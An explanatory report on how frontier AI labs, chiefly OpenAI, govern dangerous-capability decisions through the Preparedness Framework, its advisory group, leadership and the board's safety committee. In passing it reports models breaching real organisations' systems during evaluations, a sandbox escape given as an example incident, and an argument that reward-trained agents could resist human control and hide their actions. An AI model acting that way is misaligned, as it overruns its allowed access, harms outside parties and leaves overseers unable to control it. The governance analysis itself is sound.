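# Safety committees and preparedness frameworks at frontier AI labs: when they act and who decides

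## The bodies, documents and decisions involved

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish policies that describe when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further, and what the company will then do. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. To apply such a policy, a company needs people to test the models, people to advise on the results, someone to decide, and someone who can check the decision-maker.

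A frontier model is a model at or near the limit of what AI systems can do at the time. Company policies mostly leave it to judgment which models qualify. Legal definitions have to be more precise, so they rely partly on the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI therefore keeps two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers frontier models as the law defines them. The older Preparedness Framework does not depend on any legal compute threshold.

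### Why the companies wrote these policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed preparedness frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its framework that September. OpenAI followed in December. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI described the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk as "nascent and developing rapidly", and said it was setting up a team to measure that risk.

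Researchers at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, give a more general reason for writing policies in advance. Aviation and nuclear power learned much of their safety practice from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from them afterwards. The paper adds that competition may push companies to put speed first. A policy written in advance is meant to hold under that pressure.

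At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of the texts. These commitments were voluntary until California and the European Union began to write parts of them into law. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements.

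Companies can also revise these documents, so any rule quoted from them needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### From a test result to a safeguard

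A capability evaluation tests how much a model can do in a dangerous field. For biological weapons, OpenAI's testers check whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, and whether it can use outside tools, such as to order materials online.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so when a model refuses a test question, testers learn little about whether it could have answered. Users also find prompts that get around refusals (jailbreaks), and a thief who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can train the refusals away. Testers therefore often use a version that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", the most capable settings, and the best available scaffolds,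 meaning the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out.

This method can itself do damage, because the model under test is less restrained than the one customers get and, in a cybersecurity test, also has hacking tools. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed cases in which models reached the systems of real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI had a similar case in July 2026.

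Testers compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and ties both to severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target without help, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems with no human involved. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put a model in the Critical class for the first time.

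When a model crosses a threshold, the company must have safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from the model. Some safeguards, such as refusals, usage monitoring and restricting access to vetted customers, protect against malicious users. Others, such as isolating the model from the internet or requiring a human to approve its actions, protect against the model acting against its operators' intentions. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with High capability. For Critical capability, it also requires them during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

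If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. The policies define the safeguards much more vaguely than the capabilities. Stelling and colleagues looked for measurable targets for safeguards on released models, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and gave no company more than 10% on that criterion. That may be a little harsh on xAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes an xAI policy that sets a limit of 1 in 20 for answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. Other companies' standards are usually phrases like "sufficiently minimize", so somebody has to judge whether the company has met them.

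At OpenAI, the people who make that judgment receive two internal documents. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report describes the ways harm could happen, the protections against each, and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those protections in place. Residual risk is never zero for a model that crosses a threshold, so someone has to accept it on the company's behalf. This also applies before release, when OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if its residual risk is acceptable.

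### Who tests, who advises, who decides, who oversees

The evidence comes from staff who design the evaluations, run them and write up the results. At OpenAI, the preparedness team did this work. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described it in early 2025 as the group that identifies, forecasts and quantifies dangerous capabilities. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Who does the testing matters because everyone later in the process depends on what the testers chose to measure. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises companies to put testing under different management from development, so that testers can correct the developers' course.

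Advisers review the evidence and make recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards. It cannot block anything, and under the framework OpenAI Leadership can decide without it.

The decision owner is the person or body with authority to say yes or no and to accept the residual risk. At OpenAI this is OpenAI Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the CEO delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe.

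Overseers monitor the decision owner, and those with real power can overrule a decision. OpenAI gives this job to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not every company separates the two roles. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, a working group chooses which risks to raise and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, so no higher body inside the company can review it.

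Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against standards from older high-risk industries. Ten companies scored 50% or more on rules for go/no-go decisions, but nine scored 25% or less on naming an owner for the risk. OpenAI is among the nine, even though its framework plainly states who accepts residual risk. This may be because naming who signs off on a launch doesn't establish who is responsible for, say, cyber risk in the months before that decision. The scores cover only what companies had written by late 2025. Practice could be better or worse, and several policies have changed since.

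A decision can have many reviewers and no clear owner, as in this hypothetical case. A company plans to give its engineers a new coding agent that is permitted to change live systems. The evaluation team reports that the agent is good at finding security flaws. The security team confirms that the agent's credentials are suitably limited. The lawyers see no duty to notify anyone. An advisory group recommends going ahead once monitoring is running. On the planned day, monitoring is still two weeks from ready, but the engineer in charge of the rollout has four favourable reviews on file and switches the agent on. Each reviewer did its job, but no one was assigned to decide whether the company would accept two weeks of unmonitored use, so the engineer made that decision without realising it.

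### The decisions, in the order they arise

A company makes at least five kinds of consequential decision over the life of a model.

1. Whether to start or continue training. A model can acquire dangerous abilities before its training ends, and an unfinished model is already worth stealing. Eight of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported.

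2. Whether to run a dangerous test, and under what conditions: which version of the model, which tools, how much access to a network. METR found nine elements that recur across the policies. Two concern evaluations, namely how fully to draw out a model's abilities and how often to test. Permission to run a risky evaluation is not among the nine. After an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused research workloads that could run code or reach the internet. It then assessed them one by one before they could resume, according to Help Net Security.

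3. Whether to use the model internally. Internal deployment is use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, as opposed to release to customers. OpenAI brings an internal agent under its framework if the agent is a substantial advance in capability. The framework also warns that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other risk.

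4. Whether to release it. This is rarely a single yes or no. A company can open a model to vetted customers or to everyone, let customers train it further, or publish the weights. OpenAI's framework applies again when a significant change of this kind makes the earlier reports out of date.

5. Whether to withdraw it. The policies say least about this one. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI commits to halting development at the Critical threshold but does not address taking a released model out of service, and that Anthropic's policy at the time mentioned withdrawal only as a last resort. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them at all.

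Most public attention goes to release, partly because that is when outsiders get something to read. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major deployments, but not for training runs or tests. Yet more of the danger now comes before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its August 2026 account of the training pause, OpenAI wrote that building and testing a model in-house becomes riskier as the model becomes more capable. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's wording makes the SAG's part in those reviews optional, since it says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

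## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework turns test results into a decision

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is good at biology and plans to sell access to it. OpenAI first needs to know whether the model's capability in that field is High, meaning that the model would give someone with only basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer, to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the steps from that finding to a release decision.

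### The Capabilities Report

The model first takes a set of automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI releases models too often to run a laboratory study on each one, so these tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, such as whether the model can solve problems that come up in the lab work. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model may be High. It calls this score an indicative threshold. Say the threshold is 60% and the model scores 63%. (Both numbers are invented, because the framework gives no figures.)

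Staff put the scores into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, and send it to the SAG. The 63% does not settle the question. The SAG looks at all the evidence, including whether the test was any good, and then has three options:

- It can find that the model has crossed the High threshold, and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed it, and recommend no further action. OpenAI describes this option for models that score below the indicative threshold, and leaves open whether the SAG may also clear a model that scores above it.
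- It can ask for a deep dive, a slower study that checks whether the automated tests got it right. Experts might try to draw dangerous help out of the model, an outside evaluator might test it, or researchers might run a study in a real laboratory.

This leaves a lot to judgment, which OpenAI says it has used cautiously. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

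### The Safeguards Report

Suppose the SAG finds that the biology model is High. Staff may already be working on safeguards, because under the framework they start once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. They list the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm, then choose safeguards for each, along with a way to measure how well each safeguard works and the level it has to reach. If the danger is that a user could jailbreak the model, for example, OpenAI might train the model to refuse and also monitor what users ask for. It could measure how much effort hired attackers need to get past these safeguards and how long OpenAI takes to fix known jailbreaks. OpenAI gives these as examples and does not commit to using any of them for a particular launch.

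The results go into the Safeguards Report, which must also state any notable limits of its information. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse safeguards from earlier ones, which means many of these reports will contain little new information.

The SAG now weighs the strength of the safeguards against the model's abilities and the ways they could cause harm. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, it recommends release. If it is unsure, it can ask for more testing of the safeguards. If it finds them too weak, it recommends stronger ones or different conditions of release, such as limiting access to vetted laboratories.

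Neither the framework nor OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, lists a plain recommendation against release. The SAG can still come close to one by asking for safeguards that do not exist yet. But it has to state its objection as a set of conditions, and it is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". In the 2023 version, OpenAI used similar wording but added that pausing deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort. Version 2 leaves that out of its instructions to the SAG.

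*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online review of version 2, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But the reviewer noted that the safeguards sections give almost no indication of how sure OpenAI has to be, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the standard for safeguards, but the procedure is more definite, since it specifies which reports staff must write and who must read them.

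### Who holds which decision

The SAG's recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership. Appendix B of the framework, a single page, sets out who can do what.

OpenAI Leadership makes all final decisions, including those on release and residual risk. It also provides the resources to carry out the framework and appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms. The chair makes the SAG's final decisions when needed, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate.

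OpenAI says the short terms bring in fresh perspectives, while reappointment keeps experience in the group. They also make an adviser who wants to stay depend on the person receiving the advice for reappointment each year. All the members are OpenAI leaders with other jobs at the company, though the SAG may ask outside experts for an opinion.

The SAG decides a few matters itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's descriptions of how each kind of harm could happen, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI does not explain how this fits with Leadership making "all final decisions".

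Appendix B states that Leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, and adds that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by prolonging the debate. The obvious purpose is to stop the SAG from blocking a release by never finishing its review, but the clause is broader than that. Leadership doesn't have to show that the SAG is late or that there is an emergency, and it doesn't have to give a reason.

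OpenAI has a separate procedure for emergencies. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because staff learn something new about a model's safety, OpenAI can ask the SAG to review a report urgently. The SAG chair should also work with Leadership on an immediate response. The procedure doesn't automatically pause the model during the review.

Any employee who suspects a violation can report it under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports, and to take "appropriate and proportional" action if they prove correct. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. These measures would help an employee who thinks someone skipped the tests or ignored a bad result. They would help less if Leadership went ahead without consulting the SAG, because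 Appendix B allows that.

Above Leadership, the board can reverse a decision.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, as a beta, on 18 December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without its safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower. Under version 2, it can release a model rated high.

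The two ratings measure different things, so this is less of a loosening than it appears. Under the beta, OpenAI could also release a model that was high without safeguards once safeguards had brought its rating down to medium, and it counted restricting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard. The bigger change was in how OpenAI checks safeguards. Under the beta, staff ran the same capability tests again on the protected model. In version 2, OpenAI calls this approach flawed. A model trained to refuse will do badly on such a test, but the result doesn't show how the model behaves once a user has a working jailbreak. Assessing each safeguard directly is better. The drawback is that a judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient has replaced a limit on a four-step scale.

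Version 2 also covers fewer dangers. It drops persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe or do, which the beta tracked (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them, so a model's persuasive power no longer leads to a Capabilities Report or a finding by the SAG.

The decision rights hardly changed. In 2023, the CEO or a designee already made the final decision and appointed the SAG, the board could reverse decisions, and the filibuster clause had almost the same wording.

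| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | The preparedness team | Appendix B names no team |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, Leadership and the board | None specified |
| Who picks the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| What the board gets | Documents without having to ask, and a copy of each case the SAG sends to Leadership | "Visibility into processes", and reports if it requires them |
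| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a tester is available |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary, on request |
| Suspected violations | No procedure | Any employee can report one |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | Deprioritised |

These are differences in what the texts say, and OpenAI may still follow some practices it no longer promises. Some of the changes are improvements, above all the procedure for reporting violations. But the deleted requirements for a monthly report, automatic copies for the board and audits all gave people outside the CEO's control information without anyone having to ask for it.

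Version 2's omission of the preparedness team matters more given the disputed report, covered by Constantin, that OpenAI disbanded that team. Disbanding it under the beta would have left nobody assigned to run the tests. Version 2 lets any staff run them, so disbanding the team would not conflict with the framework.

OpenAI deprioritised safety drills because it would instead red-team its safeguards continuously, with people attacking them to find weaknesses. That is a good way to find holes in a monitoring system, but it won't show whether a manager would halt an expensive launch when the monitor raises an alarm. Drills let the company practise how its people would respond in a fast-moving emergency, and in the beta version of the framework OpenAI wanted them partly to see how that response would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

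Version 2 also added a clause under which OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a field if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

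A reasonable argument for this is that refusing dangerous help stops few attackers once anyone can get it from an unprotected model. But the conditions become easier to meet as the rival's behaviour gets worse. If a rival has no safeguards, nearly anything OpenAI does is stronger, and the extra harm from one more weakly protected model may look small. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

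A rival's release could also make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI using the clause, because the SAG considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has not promised any public announcement in that case.

### Which version is in force

The beta version of the framework applied from 18 December 2023 until OpenAI replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. The o3 model was part of the first launch under version 2, according to its system card (the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model).

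On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework again. The announcement included no new decision rules and no date for publishing the revised framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported OpenAI's explanation that most of the existing framework dates to December 2023 and no longer fits its systems. That description is fair for the decision rules but much less so for the thresholds and the two reports.

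OpenAI had published no new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so Version 2, from April 2025, remained the published text, including during the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI linked to that version when it classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. Later that month, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, its first release at that level (OpenAI, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows OpenAI still using the same labels on 5 November, when it gave a specialised hacking model to a small group of vetted customers.

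In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not promised to do so, but it made its first Critical release under rules it had expected to replace by then.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which is newer than version 2, refers readers to version 2's Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. Appendix B makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment the Preparedness Framework covers, but OpenAI's November account of its safety reviews, also newer than version 2, makes the SAG's part optional. The two may be compatible, because the November account also covers research and internal use, not all of which falls under the Preparedness Framework. But if OpenAI has made the SAG's review of releases optional, it has not changed Appendix B to match.

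### Does the framework guarantee anything?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what version 2 permits rather than what it seems to promise. They used affordance theory, the study of what an object makes possible and for whom, to sort the sentences that give powers or duties to OpenAI Leadership, the SAG and the board's committee by strength. A policy can allow an action, encourage or discourage it, request it, demand it, or refuse it. In their scheme, only a demand or a refusal amounts to a guarantee, because people can work around the others.

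They found no demands. OpenAI requests tests for three kinds of capability, which by their count leaves 21 of 24 recognised categories of AI risk without priority for testing. Leadership appoints the SAG, controls its resources, and may reject its recommendations or decide without it. They classed the board's oversight as only a request. The firmest rule they found for these three bodies, and the only one they classed as a refusal, is the filibuster clause, which protects leadership's power to decide from its advisers in the SAG.

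Not all of the paper's claims hold up. One of its reasons for saying the framework demands nothing is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that test no company policy could demand anything, and the framework could not deny the SAG a veto either. The paper also reads the filibuster clause as letting the CEO bypass risk evaluations. The clause lets Leadership decide without the SAG, but elsewhere the framework requires automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and nothing in Appendix B waives them. The paper's statement that the CEO co-leads the board's safety committee relies on an OpenAI post from May 2024, and Sam Altman left that committee that September.

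They also conclude that OpenAI encourages the release of models with medium capabilities, because version 2 dropped the low and medium labels. Removing those labels is weak evidence of encouragement. Their example, the o1 model, was released under the beta version, which also allowed the release of medium-capability models.

Their main finding still holds after these corrections. Under the framework, the CEO can release a model without anyone else's agreement, even if the SAG decides that its safeguards are too weak.

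OpenAI could reply that one executive should decide, because then everyone knows who made the decision. If a committee has a veto, each member can blame the others. A committee can also block a release by delaying, without having to defend a refusal. And a veto might have little effect at OpenAI, because the CEO appoints the members and could replace them when their one-year terms end.

In the biology example, the SAG finds the model's safeguards too weak and recommends access for vetted laboratories only, but the CEO wants to open the model to everyone. If the SAG had a veto, the model would stay restricted, and that protection would last at least until the next round of appointments. But the SAG could also be wrong, and might hold back a useful model for months because its members face more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

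Under the rules, the CEO can overrule the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but whether this would break the framework is less clear than Coggins and colleagues suggest. The framework also says that a High model must have sufficient safeguards before release. A CEO who agrees with the SAG that the safeguards are insufficient and releases the model anyway has violated that standard, but one who honestly thinks the SAG is mistaken can claim to have met it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because the CEO both applies the standard and makes the decision.

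The case for a single decision-maker depends on other people finding out what that person decided and why. OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, lets employees ask for a summary of the recommendation, and publishes its own reasons for major releases. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might later make them unacceptable. But it does not promise to tell the public when Leadership rejects the SAG's advice, or who made the decision if the CEO delegated it. Without that information, people outside the company can hardly hold an executive accountable for overruling advisers.

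Instead of adding a veto, OpenAI could leave the decision with the CEO but require the CEO to send the board written reasons for going against the SAG. The beta framework had part of this, because the SAG's chair shared each case with the board when sending it to Leadership. The directors would have seen the SAG's proposal for the biology model without asking. Under version 2, they can still require the same papers, but they first have to know about the case.

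## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can do

The directors whose job is to know about cases like the biology model sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under agreements OpenAI made with California and Delaware in October 2025, the SSC can halt a release on its own authority. It is much less clear whether the committee can stop a training run, a dangerous test or internal use of a model, because OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the question.

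### How the committee became independent of the CEO

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, according to OpenAI (2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes, so employees who ran those processes helped judge them. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June.

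That September, the committee recommended independent governance for safety and the board agreed. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Taylor, Altman and the employees left the committee. Morris's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) focuses on Altman's departure, which left the CEO without a seat on the committee that reviews the company's releases. The employees' departure also made the committee more independent, but it lost the members who worked with the test results every day.

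The committee's position came up again when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI had first proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, it chose a structure in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose.) The attorneys general agreed not to oppose this plan in return for commitments, including that the SSC would remain a committee of the Foundation and that the company's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when dealing with safety and security.

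### Three descriptions of the committee's power

OpenAI has set out the committee's power in three places, and the wording differs most on whether the committee can act alone.

In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board", and that this included authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. This could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release, or that they can only do so together, in which case the committee could not delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

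Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, gives the committee less power. The committee "will be given visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from OpenAI Leadership, but only the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's power is broader than the power to delay, since it applies to any decision Leadership makes under the framework, including one about further development or internal use.

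The California Attorney General's 2025 agreement with OpenAI gives the SSC the most power. Under it, the SSC "has and will continue to have" the power to require safeguards ("mitigation measures"), including stopping a release, without involving the full board. It can do this even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". In the biology example, the SSC could stop the release even if the SAG and the CEO both found the model safe enough. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same power in almost the same words.

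| | Announcement, September 2024 | Appendix B, April 2025 | California agreement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | The committee, "along with the full board" | The board | The committee |
| Other powers of the committee | Receives briefings and regular reports | Reviews decisions, requires reports | Requires safeguards, and has an "effective approval right" over some company actions |
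| Training | Oversight of the processes, no stated power to stop a run | The board can reverse Leadership's decision | Unclear |
| Internal use | Not mentioned | The board can reverse Leadership's decision | Unclear |
| Dangerous tests | Not mentioned | No stated power over individual tests | Unclear |

The phrase "has and will continue to have" implies that the committee already held this power in October 2025, six months after OpenAI published Appendix B. The power may come from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors passed unanimously on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. The California agreement refers to that resolution for the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it. If the resolution lets the committee halt a release on its own, Appendix B has understated the committee's power since publication.

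The California agreement is a better guide than the Preparedness Framework to what the committee can do about releases. OpenAI can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, but it cannot end the agreement without California's written consent, and a San Francisco court handles any dispute over it.

Despite that protection, the Foundation's directors can presumably narrow the committee's authority, unless California persuades the court that doing so breaks the agreement. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to that authority, which would be unnecessary if the authority could never change. The agreement also gives California quarterly meetings with the company's senior managers and twice-yearly meetings with the Foundation's separate mission and strategy committee, but no regular meeting with the SSC.

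The committee has less say over OpenAI's safety rules than over its releases. In September 2024, OpenAI planned to have the committee approve a new safety framework for launches. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, staff present the committee with material updates "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. The SAG makes recommendations on changes to the Preparedness Framework and Leadership decides, with no stated role for the committee.

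### Whether the power covers training and tests

The committee's power to halt covers "the release of models or AI systems". Its oversight role is wider, and under the California agreement includes safety and security in both "model development and deployment". The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

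An approval right would normally be stronger than a power to halt, because the company would have to ask first. If the right covers development, the committee could refuse a training run or a dangerous test before it began. But the agreement limits the right in two ways. The right must be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and in February 2025 OpenAI (2025) had described that practice as oversight of major model releases. It also covers only actions "relating to safety and security", a phrase OpenAI has not publicly defined. Testing a hacking model on a network with internet access is surely a security matter. Starting a larger training run is less clearly one, and managers could call it a research decision.

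OpenAI had to give California a copy of the contract, but the public has not seen it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording.

The committee might also be able to delay or set conditions on a test through its power to require mitigation measures. Suppose Kolter hears that staff are about to run that hacking test. The committee could require them to cut the internet connection first, and delay the test if they could not. The agreement does not restrict mitigation measures to models that are ready for release. The company could argue that the parties meant the power to apply only to releases, because halting a release is the most drastic measure they named. The broader reading is more natural because the committee's remit includes development, but there is no public case of the committee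 using its power this way.

The Foundation's full board can also remove the company's directors. In principle, it could stop anything the company does by replacing them with directors who would stop it. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the two boards had the same members at the time, apart from Kolter, so the directors would have been removing themselves. Hedley counted the committee's power to halt deployments among the deal's "silver linings".

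### The members and Paul Christiano's appointment

The committee had four members from September 2024 until September 2026, when Paul Christiano became the fifth.

| Member | Background and other work | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Directs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department | Observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | CEO of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer | Director |
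| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, adviser at a US government AI centre | Non-voting observer |

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. When appointed, Christiano was also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role Christiano would withdraw from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. It announced no recusals from the committee's work. The arrangement avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but CAISI loses an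 expert's help in evaluating any company's models.

Christiano's appointment may also fulfill OpenAI's promise that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board. The appointment fits Delaware's version of this commitment, which requires two such directors. California's version refers to a "current" director, which, read strictly, means someone already on the board in October 2025. Both versions seem to have the same purpose, so it would be surprising if California objected.

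In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Christiano does not think AI companies, including OpenAI, are on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Christiano calls these numbers subjective beliefs and does not claim to have a model that produces them.

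The argument behind the estimates has two parts. First, AI systems may soon do all of the work of AI research. Each improvement would then make the automated researchers better or more numerous, so they would find the next one faster. If this feedback outweighs shortages of computing power and diminishing returns, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Second, companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to resist human control and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents have made this worry more than theoretical. Rapid progress would leave less time to fix the problem and make failure more harmful.

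If this is right, much of the danger would arise inside OpenAI, from models that its researchers use to build better ones. Christiano is most worried about what happens before release, but the committee's most clearly stated power is over release itself. It could block the release of all those models and still leave most of that danger in place.

### What the committee depends on

The committee learns about a model mainly from the people who want to release it. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases. It also receives regular reports on current and future models, including how they behave after release, and has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the company's directors. These rights are useful, but much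 of this information reaches the committee only after a manager has decided that it deserves a director's attention. The committee can require a report on an incident such as a model escaping its sandbox, but it may not know to do so unless someone tells it about the incident.

The members are also part-time directors, and several have demanding jobs elsewhere. They would need staff to read test logs or question engineers between meetings. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*), but those people work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

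The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, about five months after the restructuring, mainly for grantmaking and general operations. Elon Musk's lawyer emphasized the late hiring when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial that spring, Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The campaign's review treats this testimony as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the Foundation's oversight role. The review relies heavily on an answer to a question about research staff, but the hiring record also supports its interpretation.

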